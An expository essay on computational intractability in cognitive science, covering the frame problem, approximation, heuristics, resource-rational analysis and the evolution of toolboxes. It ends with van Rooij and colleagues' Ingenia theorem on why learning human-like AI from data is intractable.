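Fodor called the difficulty the frame problem, a name he borrowed from artificial intelligence. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the original version in 1969, as a problem about writing logical descriptions of actions. Painting a box changes its colour but not its position, and a logical program can't assume the position stays the same unless someone states it. *The Frame Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that M actions and N properties require almost M ×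 N extra statements, so a hundred actions and a thousand properties would need nearly 100,000. Researchers have largely solved this version. The STRIPS format, for instance, lists only what each action changes and leaves everything else as it was.

The philosophical version of the frame problem is how anyone can tell which beliefs matter. Daniel Dennett illustrated it with a robot that has to fetch an object from a wagon in a room with a bomb. The first design has the information that the bomb is on the wagon, but fails to work out that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb with it. The second tries to work out every consequence, and is still calculating how often the wheels will turn when the bomb explodes. The third is designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, but runs out of time listing them.

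Fodor concluded that a central process would have to search far too much. He argued that a person can't go through everything she believes just to decide whether clouds are a reason to carry an umbrella. Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, object that a large store of beliefs doesn't by itself make a problem intractable. Tractability concerns how fast the work grows, and checking beliefs one by one takes only twice as long when the number of beliefs doubles. If the beliefs are in a suitable order, finding one among a billion takes about thirty comparisons.

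Parallel processing also helps much more here than in exhaustive search over combinations. A single processor that checks a thousand beliefs a second would take almost twelve days to check a billion, while a million such processors would take one second.

But finding a belief quickly is only useful if the person knows what to look for. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but someone has to type in those words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that the real puzzle is how a mind works out that bananas and mandolins are relevant.

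There are two proposals for how it might do so with little computation. Clark bases one on Jon Kleinberg's method for searching the web. More than a million pages used the word "Harvard", and the university's own page wasn't the one that used it most. Kleinberg's method starts with the top results of an ordinary search and adds pages linked to them. It then uses the pattern of links, rather than the text, to identify the most authoritative pages. Clark suggests that brains could use the associations between pieces of knowledge in the same way. A search could then be sensitive to a large network without examining everything in it. But links record connections that someone has already made, whereas an analogy often depends on knowledge from a subject that nobody had thought relevant.

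Shanahan and Baars propose that many specialised processes run at the same time and compete for access to a global workspace, which broadcasts the winner's information to all the others. When a person looks at an inkblot, a process that responds to elephant shapes becomes active by itself, so she doesn't have to ask in turn whether the blot is a face, a butterfly or an elephant. No central process has to consider every possibility, but each specialised process still has to signal how relevant its information is. The shape of an inkblot can provide that signal, but it is less clear what would provide it when an unfamiliar problem resembles an old one only in its underlying structure.

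Fodor drew a much stronger conclusion than van Rooij and Guest do. He thought central processes probably weren't computations, at least in general. Pinker, in *So How Does the Mind Work?*, replies that a mind can be a computational system without having the architecture of a Turing machine. That is a good answer to an objection about architecture, but it doesn't help with an intractable problem, because any physically realistic machine is at most polynomially faster than a Turing machine if the Invariance Thesis is right.

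*Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* offers another reply, that Fodor's case depends on a standard of rationality nobody could satisfy. People do overlook relevant facts. Fodor answered that pointing to human mistakes doesn't explain how people limit their search, or why those limits so often work. He was right to ask for an explanation, but his answer doesn't show that the explanation must involve an intractable computation.

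### What makes a general problem hard?

The difficulty depends on what a person has to compute from her beliefs. Suppose a detective has forty witness statements about a burglary. To find every statement that mentions a red car, she reads each one once. Now suppose some pairs of statements contradict each other, and she wants to believe as many as she can without a contradiction. This is equivalent to the host's problem of inviting the largest group of guests who won't quarrel. Forty statements can form about 10^12 different sets, and the problem is NP-hard in general.

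The second task, a simple model of belief revision, is intractable even though all the statements concern one burglary, so encapsulation doesn't guarantee tractability. Shanahan and Baars make a similar point about logical inference. If every mental process proved theorems in standard first-order logic, where no algorithm can settle every case, the encapsulated processes would have the same problem as the central ones.

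A judgement can also depend on everything and still be tractable. The average of a billion numbers depends on every one of them, yet a computer can calculate it in a single pass. The detective's second task is hard because the value of believing one statement depends on which others she believes, and these dependencies can form any pattern.

Even then, some general problems are easy. Sorting works for names, prices, dates or anything else that has an order. A more surprising example is assigning twenty workers to twenty jobs, one each, when each worker is better at some jobs than others. Each choice limits the others, and there are 2.4 × 10^18 possible assignments. But a standard algorithm finds the best one in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the number of workers, which is 8,000 for twenty workers. If each job also needs its own room, and only certain combinations of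 worker, job and room are possible, even finding out whether everyone can be placed is NP-complete.

The two versions of the assignment problem are equally general in subject matter, since either could be about nurses and shifts or actors and roles. The second is harder because its inputs can have a more complicated structure. A trade-off between generality and tractability can therefore mean two things, depending on whether "general" describes the subjects a model covers or the input structures it accepts. Hardness proofs concern structure, but Van Rooij and Guest define domain-generality by subject, so a model that accepts only some input structures may still be domain-general in their sense.

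Generality and intractability are related in practice. A model that has to cover cooking, travel and burglary can't assume much about how the parts of a situation fit together, so theorists tend to allow every structure. Van Rooij says that cognitive capacities need expressive formalisms, and that expressive functions are usually intractable if their inputs are unrestricted. But no theorem implies that a model covering every subject must accept every structure.

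Rich and colleagues report another disagreement, about whether classical rational action is intractable because it requires the best action or because it is domain-general. The results on planning and choice suggest that neither feature alone explains the hardness. STRIPS planning is PSPACE-complete even when any plan will do, so dropping the requirement for the best plan doesn't make it tractable. Choosing the best set of toppings is easy if the toppings don't interact, even though the same model applies to books, tools or anything else.

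The trade-off is therefore a generalisation from the models people have analysed. If it covered all functions, easy general ones such as sorting would refute it, so van Rooij and Guest restrict their claim to "substantive" capacities. Sorting is arguably a much smaller achievement than planning a career, but "substantive" has no mathematical definition. If a defender could dismiss any tractable general model by saying that the ability it captures is not substantive, no evidence could count against the claim. To avoid this, the defender has to say in advance which abilities count, as van Rooij and Guest do with their list.

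### How far do the published results support the trade-off?

Van Rooij lists hardness results for models of perception, language, reasoning, categorisation, decision-making and motor planning. The results also cover rival schools of thought. Supporters of neural networks criticised symbolic theories as intractable, and supporters of Bayesian models, which represent beliefs as probabilities, made the same criticism of logic-based theories. Later analyses showed that neural-network and Bayesian theories can be intractable too. She adds that even theories based on simple shortcuts seem to lose their advantage outside toy problems.

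This breadth makes it unlikely that the pattern comes from one unlucky choice of formalism. But the results aren't independent evidence in the way that separate experiments might be, because many of the proofs work by showing that a model can represent the same few kinds of conflict, such as guests who have quarrelled. The results may all reflect theorists' habit of letting a model accept any pattern of conflicts and then requiring an answer that respects all of them. If people's situations rarely contain such patterns, we could learn little about people from the proofs, even if every proof is correct.

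The models that researchers choose to analyse are probably not a fair sample either. Someone who suspects that a model is hard has a reason to look for a proof, and a proof of NP-hardness is publishable. The observation that an exemplar model only has to compare a new item with each stored one would be difficult to publish. Much of the work also comes from a small group. Van Rooij is an author of both papers she cites for the intractability of neural-network and Bayesian theories, although Bylander, Tsotsos, Ristad and others reached hardness results separately.

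For this reason, we can't estimate what share of cognitive models are intractable by counting published results, though the proofs themselves are still valid. For a fairer estimate, we could choose models without regard to difficulty, such as every formal model that one journal published in a decade, and analyse all of them.

Selective publication is a weaker explanation for why tractable general models seem to be missing. A single convincing example would refute the claim, so a researcher who had a tractable model of general planning would have a strong reason to publish it. Such a model could more easily have been published but overlooked, because its author never analysed how its running time grows or because it appeared in an engineering journal that psychologists don't read.

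### Can a restricted model still be general?

Fixed-parameter tractable models are the most promising candidates for a counterexample to the trade-off between generality and tractability, because they can restrict the structure of an input without restricting its subject. A counterexample would have to apply to any subject, have small parameters in the situations people handle, and predict what people do.

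The topping model with at most k interacting items applies to any kind of choice. That limit is plausible for a pizza, but a doctor choosing treatments for a patient with several illnesses may have to consider dozens of interacting drugs. Similarly, the parameters in van de Pol and colleagues' model of tracking other people's beliefs may not stay small outside the laboratory.

Structure mapping with little repetition comes closest to being both general and tractable. It can compare large descriptions of any two subjects, as long as each kind of relation occurs only a few times. But Wareham and colleagues only conjectured that people's descriptions have so little repetition, and the model leaves out how people form those descriptions. Defenders of the trade-off could argue that this omitted step is the intractable part, but that would also need a proof.

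So none of these models has yet been shown to be both general and psychologically plausible. Rich and colleagues mention the possibility that the world is "friendly", meaning that people tend to encounter problems they can solve. If so, a model could cover every subject and still be fast on nearly all the inputs people encounter. They say this isn't yet an explanation, because someone still has to specify what the friendly situations have in common. For structure mapping, researchers could begin by collecting analogies from conversations, classrooms and newspapers, and counting how often each relation occurs in the situations being compared.

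## Do approximation, heuristics or specialised modules solve the problem?

A theorist who restricts the inputs of structure mapping still assumes that people find the best mapping. Many psychologists would rather keep the inputs general and assume that people do something less demanding. People might settle for an answer close to the right one, follow a rule of thumb, or rely on specialised mental modules that evolved for the problems they face.

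### What does "close to the right answer" mean?

An answer can be close in at least three ways, according to van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*. For someone choosing pizza toppings, they are:

- value: the chosen pizza is worth nearly as much as the best one
- structure: it has nearly the same toppings as the best one
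- likelihood: the chooser will probably pick the best one

A pizza can be 95% as good as the best one without sharing any of its toppings, and one that differs by a single topping can be horrible if that topping clashes with the rest, as pineapple might with olives.

Whether a fast method can guarantee a good value depends on the problem. For the knapsack problem, a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee at least 99% of the maximum value. But unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee the host a group even a hundredth the size of the largest one in which no two guests have quarrelled.

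Finding an answer that is close in structure to the exact one is often no easier than finding the exact one. Suppose a fast method never got more than three toppings wrong. We could combine four copies of the same pizza problem into one large problem, with no interactions between copies, and run the method on it. With at most three mistakes across four copies, at least one copy must be exactly right. We could find it by comparing the values of the four pizzas, which would solve the original problem. Van Rooij and colleagues report that many functions associated with cognition seem to allow this kind of copying.

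Probable correctness doesn't help either, if it has to hold for every input. If a fast method could answer any yes-or-no question about pizzas correctly two times out of three, we could run it 101 times and take the majority answer, which would have less than a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. That would be a fast and almost certain way of solving an NP-hard problem, which most theorists believe is impossible.

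### Approximating a Bayesian model

Bayesian models of the mind face this problem often, because their supporters usually accept that exact calculation is intractable and say that people approximate it. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011), in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, test this defence on a calculation that many such models contain:

In the *Most Probable Explanation* problem, the input is a set of hypotheses, a set of observations, and a network that specifies how the probability of each fact depends on others. The output is the combination of true and false hypotheses that is most probable given the observations.

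A mechanic who considers thirty possible faults in a car has about a billion combinations to choose from. Finding the most probable one is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is close to the maximum. Kwisthout and colleagues also cite a proof that finding a combination with a probability of at least q is NP-hard for any q between 0 and 1.

It can be hard to find even one combination with a probability above zero, because the observations may rule some combinations out completely. For example, the mechanic may infer from the lights that the battery or the switch is faulty, and from the horn that the switch or the fuse is fine. With enough conditions like these, finding a possible combination amounts to finding a way to make a logical formula true.

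Modellers often approximate probabilities by sampling. In the simplest version, the mechanic imagines many cars with random faults and keeps those that behave like the car in front of her. If she has made forty independent observations, each with an even chance of turning out as it did, only about one imagined car in 10^12 will match them all. At the textbook's rate of 100 cars a second, she would need about 350 years to find one. Cleverer methods steer the samples towards likely matches, but Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that calculating these probabilities is intractable in general, whether exactly or by sampling.

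This seems to conflict with the experience of modellers, whose sampling programs often run fast and give good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that the programs do well on some kinds of input, but the model covers many more. Certain sampling methods have also been proved to reach the exact answer, but the proofs assume unlimited time.

Restricting the shape of the network does make the problem tractable. If only one path connects any two facts, the network is a tree, and a program can work inwards from its ends and deal with each part once. Tree width measures how far a network is from this shape. With n yes-or-no facts and a tree width of w, the work grows roughly as n × 2^w. A network of 100 facts with a tree width of 3 takes about 800 steps. If the facts are 40 diseases and 60 symptoms, and every disease can cause every symptom, the tree width is 40 and the network takes about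 10^14 steps.

When the tree width is small, a program can find the exact answer, so approximation is unnecessary. Approximation would help more if some cases were hard to solve exactly but easy to approximate, as with the knapsack problem. For a close relative of Most Probable Explanation, Kwisthout (2015) called it unclear whether any conditions make approximation tractable without also making the exact calculation tractable.

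### Behaving "as if"

The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford defend intractable models differently, arguing that a rational model describes people's behaviour without implying that people carry out its calculations. Birds fly without knowing any aerodynamics, and most economists think that shoppers only behave as if they had calculated the best purchase. If nobody does the calculations, it shouldn't matter that they would take too long.

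Van Rooij and colleagues reply that this depends on what people do instead, and they consider five possibilities. The first is that behaviour comes from a physical process that isn't a computation. Researchers have claimed, for instance, that soap bubbles efficiently solve the NP-hard problem of finding the shortest network that connects a set of points, but such claims have not survived examination. Chater and Oaksford don't seem to hold this view, since they say people use successful algorithms.

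A hardness proof covers every algorithm, so it would still apply if the calculation were unconscious and looked nothing like a statistician's working. Evolution or learning could explain fast responses if people had an answer stored in advance for every input, but they constantly understand sentences and make plans that neither they nor their ancestors have met before.

The fourth possibility is that people use heuristics, simple procedures that don't always give the model's answer, so the model and the heuristic make different predictions. If a volunteer draws a tour that is too long, the result confirms a theory that she uses some heuristic and disconfirms the theory that she finds the shortest tour. The theorist can resolve this conflict by making the heuristic's inputs and outputs the new computational-level model, but this means giving up the intractable one. The fifth possibility is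 that people approximate the model within some limit, but someone would have to show that this is tractable for that particular model.

A defender can still use an intractable model as a placeholder until researchers find out what people compute. Van Rooij and colleagues accept this as a temporary measure, and much good research has worked this way. For example, researchers needed the model of the shortest tour to measure how much longer people's tours are.

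They also propose a meaning of "as if" that they accept. People may compute a restricted, tractable function that gives the same answers as the general model in normal circumstances, just as birds can fly in ordinary winds but not in every possible storm. People would then behave as if they were computing the general function in those circumstances, but elsewhere their answers should start to differ from the model's.

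### Making the best use of limited thinking

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths include the limits in the model from the start. Their approach, resource-rational analysis, assumes that people use whichever method of thinking gives the best balance between results and effort. In its simplest form, the value of a method h is

value(h) = expected utility of the action that h produces − cost of running h

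Suppose that comparing every possible order for a day's errands gives a plan worth 100 but takes time and effort worth 60, for a net value of 40. Always going to the nearest shop next gives a plan worth 90 and takes time and effort worth 5, for a net value of 85. A resource-rational person therefore uses the second method, although it doesn't give her the best plan.

Griffiths (2020) argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that many features of human thought follow from limits like these. In his Rubik's cube example, computers have found a solution of at most 20 moves for every position, but these solutions fill a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, using sequences that fit in a short booklet. Griffiths also suggests that people divide problems into subgoals because they can't plan all the way to the final goal.

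*A resource-rational analysis of human planning* introduced an experiment that makes some of the steps of planning visible. Lieder, Griffiths and their collaborators later used it in a larger series of studies. Participants moved a cartoon spider three steps through a web in which each of 16 places hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. They could click on a place to see its value before moving, but each click made them wait three seconds. The researchers treated the clicks as steps of thought and calculated which clicking strategy gave the best balance between points and clicks.

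In the first experiment, 95 people earned an average of 0.92 points less per round than they could have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than they would have by clicking at random. They explored a route that looked best so far with 81.5% of their clicks, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. The model of optimal clicking fitted 45 people better than any other model. Some version of a simpler rule, to keep exploring the most promising route, fitted 41 others best.

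People also changed their strategy when the web changed. In a later experiment they could click anywhere, and when the largest gains and losses were at the ends of the routes, they tended to look there first. When values were equally spread out, 92.4% of their clicks followed a route forwards from a place they had already seen, more than the 75.5% the optimal model predicted. Still, the model explained people's behaviour better than combinations of known planning shortcuts in seven of the eight environments tested.

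This is good evidence that people adjust how they plan to the situation. But the webs were tiny, the revealed values stayed on the screen, and the outcome of every move was certain. The spider had only eight possible routes, so anyone who saw all 16 values could have found the best one with pencil and paper. Choosing what to click next is a far larger problem, with more than four billion possible patterns of revealed values. The researchers don't claim that people solve it, and they don't know how people come so close. A strategy that considered only the benefit of the next click earned less and predicted people's behaviour poorly.

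### Why choosing a method can be harder than choosing an action

The spider experiment illustrates a general difficulty. A person could use very simple methods, such as "choose plan A without thinking", "choose plan B without thinking" and so on for every plan. These all take equally little effort, so the best of them is the one that names the best plan. To find the best method for a single situation, a person would have to do the planning she was trying to avoid.

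Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who studies simple heuristics, and his colleagues made a broader objection, which Rich and colleagues quote, that optimisation gets mathematically harder with every added constraint. This is too sweeping, since limiting the inputs can make a problem easier. But it is fair when the constraint adds a downside that the thinker has to weigh against everything else.

Resource-rational theorists can answer that people choose methods for whole classes of situations, not afresh each time. Over hundreds of trips, people can learn that a rule such as "go to the nearest shop next" works well. Lieder and Griffiths also suggest that people use a further heuristic to choose among heuristics, but the theorist then has to explain where that heuristic came from. Lieder and Griffiths say that evolution has already produced a good mechanism for most decisions.

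### Simple heuristics and specialised modules

Gigerenzer's own theory starts from heuristics instead of optimisation. He proposes that the mind has an adaptive toolbox, a collection of simple heuristics that each work well in certain environments. *Embodied Heuristics* argues that Herbert Simon, who coined the term "bounded rationality", meant the study of how people actually decide when the conditions for ideal rationality don't hold, not optimisation under constraints.

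According to *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, a heuristic in the toolbox consists of a rule for searching for information, a rule for stopping the search, and a rule for deciding. For example, someone guessing which of two tennis players will win can check whether she recognises only one of the names and, if so, stop there and pick that player. Many heuristics can be written as a fast-and-frugal tree, a short list of questions with an action attached to each. The person goes down the list and takes the action attached to the first question whose answer is yes, or a default action if every answer is no.

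A tree with five questions never needs more than five checks, even if the situation contains thousands of facts. Ignoring most of the facts doesn't always reduce accuracy, either. According to Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019) in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, perhaps the most striking evidence for the programme is that simple heuristics sometimes appear to do better than weighing and averaging all the information. *More Thumbs Than Rules* mentions heuristics that predict heart attacks about as well as slow and complex medical procedures.

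According to massive modularity, the mind works quickly by dividing the work among specialised, encapsulated systems called modules. Its supporters, among them Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Dan Sperber, hold that modules make up the whole mind, not only Fodor's input systems. One proposed module detects people who cheat in social exchanges.

A situation with sixty yes-or-no features has about 10^18 possible combinations of them, but a module that uses only five features has to handle just 32. Twelve such modules could cover all sixty features with 384 cases in total. The modules reduce computation by ignoring how features in different modules interact. A cheat-detecting module would misjudge a broken promise if the excuse for it depended on information that only another module could use.

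Some supporters define modules more weakly, as processes that are specialised for certain jobs but can draw on any information. Rich and colleagues point out that hardly anyone disputes that the mind has specialised parts in this sense. Under this weaker definition, modularity also no longer guarantees tractability, because a specialised process with access to all information can still face an intractable problem.

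Even with the strict definition, something has to select the right module or heuristic for each situation. The toolbox theory includes a selector, which can itself be a fast-and-frugal tree, so both selecting and applying a heuristic are fast. But the selector and the heuristics have to suit the environment. Recognising a name is a good guide to tennis results but not to which mushrooms are edible, since many people have heard of the death cap. Both theories rely on evolution, or a mixture of evolution and learning, to produce this fit.

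### Can evolution find the right tools?

Maria Otworowska and colleagues analysed this matching as a computational problem in 2018. Rich and colleagues restated and extended the analysis a year later:

In the *Toolbox Adaptation* problem, the input is a set of situations, each with events that are present or absent; a set of actions, some of them satisfactory in each situation; limits on the size of the toolbox; and a minimum success rate. The output is a toolbox within those limits that chooses a satisfactory action in at least that share of situations.

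The problem is NP-hard. The proof translates a standard NP-hard problem into this one. The standard problem is like placing fire stations in a town so that every district has a station in it or next door. In a simplified version of the translation, each district becomes a situation in which the right action is to flee. Each possible station becomes an event that is present in the situations for its own district and the neighbouring ones. In one further situation, no events are present and the right action is to stay. A single fast-and-frugal tree with at most five questions can be right in every situation only if five fire stations are enough for the town.

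Any given tree is very easy to use, but finding the right one is hard because it means finding a small set of questions that fits the whole environment. The problem remains NP-hard with only two actions, so the difficulty doesn't come from richer heuristics or a larger choice of actions.

In their 2020 paper, Rich and colleagues generalised this to all three theories. They studied the problem of finding a mind of a given type that acts well enough on average and keeps its resource use within a limit. They proved that this problem is intractable for toolboxes, massively modular minds and resource-rational minds. In the modular case they excluded minds with nearly one module per situation, because these would be tables of stored answers.

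A mind that always finds the action with the highest expected utility turned out to be tractable to evolve, because one short program can search through every possibility in any environment. This doesn't make classical rationality a better theory of people, since an animal running that program couldn't finish calculating in time to escape a predator. The comparison does show that making thinking tractable can make a mind harder to evolve. Rich and colleagues conclude that the three theories have moved the difficulty from the mind to evolution without removing it.

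### Does evolution need to solve the problem?

An animal only has to do well enough to survive and reproduce, so evolution doesn't have to produce the best possible mind. The theorems partly allow for this, because Toolbox Adaptation stays NP-hard for any fixed success rate above zero. At first sight, this suggests that even a toolbox that works 1% of the time is hard to find.

That conclusion is too strong, because the result covers environments where success is very rare. Suppose every situation has at least one satisfactory action. If there are two actions to choose from, an animal that always takes the one that is right more often succeeds at least half the time. With ten actions, the best single habit succeeds at least a tenth of the time. A 1% success rate can be hard to reach only if there are more than a hundred actions or if many situations have no satisfactory action. So "good enough"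 is a serious reply when the standard is low compared with what a simple habit achieves. It is a weaker reply for the toolbox theory, because the theory's supporters want to explain why people are often highly accurate.

Rich and colleagues examined whether evolution might have found good toolboxes more easily because our ancestors lived in environments where such toolboxes existed, and because those environments changed slowly. A guarantee that a good toolbox exists doesn't make finding one tractable. If a fast method could always find one under that guarantee, we could run it without the guarantee and check the result. Passing the check would show that a good toolbox exists, and failing would show that none does.

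Adapting a toolbox is also hard when the environment changes slowly. Suppose there were a fast way to repair the toolbox whenever the environment changed by one event, action or situation. We could then start from a tiny environment, add the pieces of a large one in a suitable order, and repair the toolbox after each addition. A modest number of fast repairs would solve the whole problem. Since the whole problem is hard, the repairs can't all be fast.

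Another answer is that evolution is random and has no goal, so it doesn't run an algorithm for anything. Rich and colleagues agree that evolution is random, but reply that a random search can't reliably solve problems that are intractable for other methods, and that adding culture or learning doesn't change this. Huge populations help only a little. If a trillion animals in each of a trillion generations had each tried a different toolbox, they would have covered 10^24 toolboxes, about as many as there are ways to set eighty yes-or-no switches.

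*More Thumbs Than Rules* raises the possibility that heuristics are exaptations, traits that began with one function, or none, and later took on another. If so, evolution never had to search for a toolbox suited to the decisions people now face. But theorists would then need another explanation for why the tools fit those decisions so well.

Griffiths compares evolution to pre-training, in which engineers train a machine-learning system on a large body of data before it learns a particular task. On this view, evolution supplies useful biases and each person learns the rest from limited experience. This is more plausible than a toolbox that is complete at birth. Rich and colleagues make a similar guess, that evolution did part of the work and left people able to put together their own strategies. This division also means that each person still faces some of the difficulty, with much less time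 than evolution had.

The most important limit on these theorems is that they concern the worst case. They rule out a process that reliably produces a good toolbox in every possible environment, but humans evolved in a particular series of environments. Rich and colleagues accept this and say that the toolbox theory is incomplete rather than false. Its supporters have to explain what made good tools easy to find in those environments, rather than simply crediting evolution with the match between tools and situations.

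Evolution might improve the tools separately. Suppose a heuristic asks five questions out of a possible hundred, each about whether an event is present or absent, and chooses among ten actions. There are about 3 × 10^17 such heuristics, so evolution could have tried them all within our generous 10^24 tests. If each heuristic affects survival independently of the others, evolution can find ten of them one at a time, in about 3 × 10^18 tests. If the value of each depends on what the others do, evolution may have to search through sets of ten, of which there are about 10^168.

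The difference is the same as that between toppings that interact and toppings that don't. Biologists and psychologists could look for evidence about it by, for instance, simulating animals in environments modelled on real ones and checking whether heuristics for food, predators and mates can improve one by one.

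## What does the theorem on learning human-like behaviour prove?

A toolbox of heuristics can be easy to use but very hard to find. Evolution is one way to search for a mind that works, and machine learning gives engineers another. In machine learning, a computer adjusts a program until it fits a large collection of examples. If the examples record what people do in all kinds of situations, the resulting program might plan, draw analogies and form categories on any subject, without anyone first writing down a general theory of these abilities.

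Versions of this hope are common. Carvalho and Lampinen (2025) argue in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* that progress in AI can help cognitive scientists build theories that cover the full range of natural behaviour. In *The Parameters of Educability*, Valiant (2024) regards the recent successes of machine learning as strong evidence that efficient computational models are the right way to understand cognition. Some AI companies go further and claim that human-level AI is inevitable and close.

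Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue on mathematical grounds that the hope of building a human-like system by learning from data is mistaken. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to do this under ideal conditions, and prove that her problem is intractable. They call this result the Ingenia theorem.

### Dr. Ingenia's problem

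Ingenia collects observations of people. Each observation pairs a situation with something a person did in it, both written as strings of zeros and ones. A situation has n digits, so there are 2^n possible situations, which is more than a million when n = 20.

For each situation s, B_s is the set of acceptable behaviours, meaning those a human might show. If someone says "good morning", a person might return the greeting or nod, but probably wouldn't recite a phone number. If there are 1,024 possible behaviours and four are acceptable in each situation, a program that picks behaviours at random will act acceptably 4 times in 1,024, or about 0.4% of the time. This is the chance level, |B_s| / |B|, where B is the set of all behaviours.

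The problem *AI-by-Learning* takes as input a maximum program size K and a way of sampling situation-behaviour pairs from a distribution D, which fixes how often each pair occurs. The required output is a program no larger than K that, in a newly sampled situation, behaves acceptably with probability at least |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Ingenia's method only has to find such a program with probability δ(n). Both δ(n) and ε(n) can be small, as long as they are "non-negligible", which means at least 1/n^d for some constant d once n is large enough. With d = 1 and n = 100, the method would only need to find a program that beats chance by one percentage point in one attempt out of a hundred.

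A simple example shows how low this standard is. Suppose a person can either take an umbrella or leave it at home, and exactly one choice is acceptable in each situation, so a random guess is right half the time. Each situation consists of three yes-or-no facts: whether it is raining, whether the forecast predicts rain, and whether the person is driving. She takes the umbrella if it is raining or the forecast predicts rain, unless she is driving, so she takes it in three of the eight possible situations. If all eight are equally common, a program that always leaves the umbrella at home is right 62.5% of the time, which easily meets the standard even though the program has learned nothing about rain.

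AI-by-Learning can therefore be hard only for distributions where simple habits like this do no better than chance.

Van Rooij and colleagues made the task easy on purpose, so that a proof of hardness would also apply to engineers in worse circumstances. They grant Ingenia five advantages:

- She can sample at random and without bias.
- Her data contain no noise or errors, whereas real training data come largely from the internet, without their original context.
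- She can use any method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- She only has to do slightly better than chance, slightly more often than chance.
- A program that meets the standard exists.

The last advantage follows from the assumption that cognition is a kind of computation. If it is, the process that produces people's behaviour is itself a suitable program. The proof would still hold if the tractable cognition thesis were true, because it allows every candidate program to run in polynomial time. The difficulty lies in finding the program, even if the program itself runs quickly.

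### A hard problem about rules and noise

To prove that AI-by-Learning is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues start from another problem that has no special connection to people.

The problem *Perfect-vs-Chance* takes as input a maximum program size k and a way of sampling pairs that each consist of a string of n digits and a single digit, 0 or 1. The input is promised to fit one of two cases. In the perfect case, some efficient program no larger than k always predicts the single digit from the string. In the chance case, every program of that size is right with a probability of at most 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. The task is to decide which case holds.

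For c = 1/2 and n = 100, the limit in the chance case is about 50.1%. For n = 10,000, it exceeds one half by less than 10^−30. If someone supplied the program, we could easily tell 100% from 50% by testing it. Otherwise, we have to search for it, and a failed search doesn't show that no such program exists.

Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that this problem is NP-hard. The reduction makes random choices, so it is a slightly looser kind of translation than the ones described so far. Ker-I Ko had asked in 1991 whether learning efficient programs is NP-hard, and had shown that no proof could establish this if it would still work when every computer could consult the same outside source of answers. Most of the usual proof techniques have this property, so Hirahara needed a proof without it.

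We can picture Hirahara's hard cases as a lamp with a panel of 100 switches. Only some of the switches are connected, and the lamp is on whenever an odd number of those are up, so flipping any one of them turns it on or off. The 100 switch positions are the string, and the state of the lamp is the digit to predict. If people set the switches at random, always guessing "on" is right half the time. Someone who has identified all but one of the connected switches does no better, because the last one reverses the answer half the time.

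A wiring that fits the observations is easy to find, because each observation gives an equation about which switches are connected, and there is a standard method for solving simultaneous equations. Hirahara proved that it is hard to decide whether any of the wirings that fit has a short description, such as "every third switch".

So the result depends on the size limit. A complete list of which switches are connected takes 100 digits, and adding a few fixed instructions turns it into a program that predicts the lamp perfectly. The chance case can arise in this example only if k is too small to allow that program. In the hard cases, then, the program must be shorter than the description of roughly one situation.

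### From a fast learner to a contradiction

Suppose Ingenia has a polynomial-time method for AI-by-Learning. We can use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance by treating each string as a situation and its single digit as the only acceptable behaviour, and setting K to k. There are two possible behaviours, so chance is one half. Say n is 100 and, whenever a suitable program exists, one in a hundred runs of the method produces a program that is right at least 51% of the time.

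1. Run the method 1,000 times, each time with new samples, to get 1,000 programs.
2. Test every program on a million fresh samples and count how often it is right. The tests have to be fresh because a program might have stored some of the answers it was trained on.
3. Keep the program with the highest score.
4. If its score is above 50.5%, answer that the perfect case holds. Otherwise answer that the chance case holds.

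In the perfect case, a suitable program exists, so each run has a 1% chance of producing one. The probability that all 1,000 runs fail is about 1 in 23,000. With a million tests, a program's measured score will almost certainly be within 0.3 percentage points of its true success rate, so a program that is right 51% of the time should score above 50.5%.

In the chance case, no program of the permitted size is right more than about 50.1% of the time, so the method can't return a better one. Even with luck, the highest score among the 1,000 programs will almost certainly be below 50.5%.

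This takes 1,000 runs and a billion tests. As n grows, the gap between the two cases shrinks only polynomially, so the number of runs and tests grows only polynomially. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give us a fast and very reliable method for Perfect-vs-Chance, and through it for every problem in NP.

That is a contradiction only if no such method exists. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error rate of at most one third on every input. The theorem assumes that BPP doesn't contain all of NP, which is unproven but widely believed. This assumption implies that P ≠ NP and may be slightly stronger. But many theorists suspect that randomised algorithms can't solve any more yes-or-no problems in polynomial time than deterministic ones can, which would make the two claims equivalent.

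The argument only works if the learner succeeds on every distribution that can be sampled efficiently, because the samples the learner gets are about lamps instead of people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to drawing a conclusion about human behaviour from a result about all such distributions.

The theorem also doesn't establish how large n has to be before learning becomes impractical. Van Rooij and colleagues write that situations of human-level complexity would take an "astronomical" amount of resources, but the proof rules out only polynomial growth.

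### Older limits on learning

Engineers usually train networks that have far more parameters than an input has digits. The lamp cases involve very small programs, so they aren't good evidence that networks this large are hard to train. Results from the 1980s cover large programs, but they rely on a different assumption.

In 1984, Leslie Valiant introduced what is now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner receives random examples that follow an unknown rule from a known class. It must find, in polynomial time and with high probability, a hypothesis that gives the right answer for nearly all new examples. It must do this for every rule in the class and every distribution of examples. Valiant still regards this as the right definition of learning from examples, and says that large language models essentially do this.

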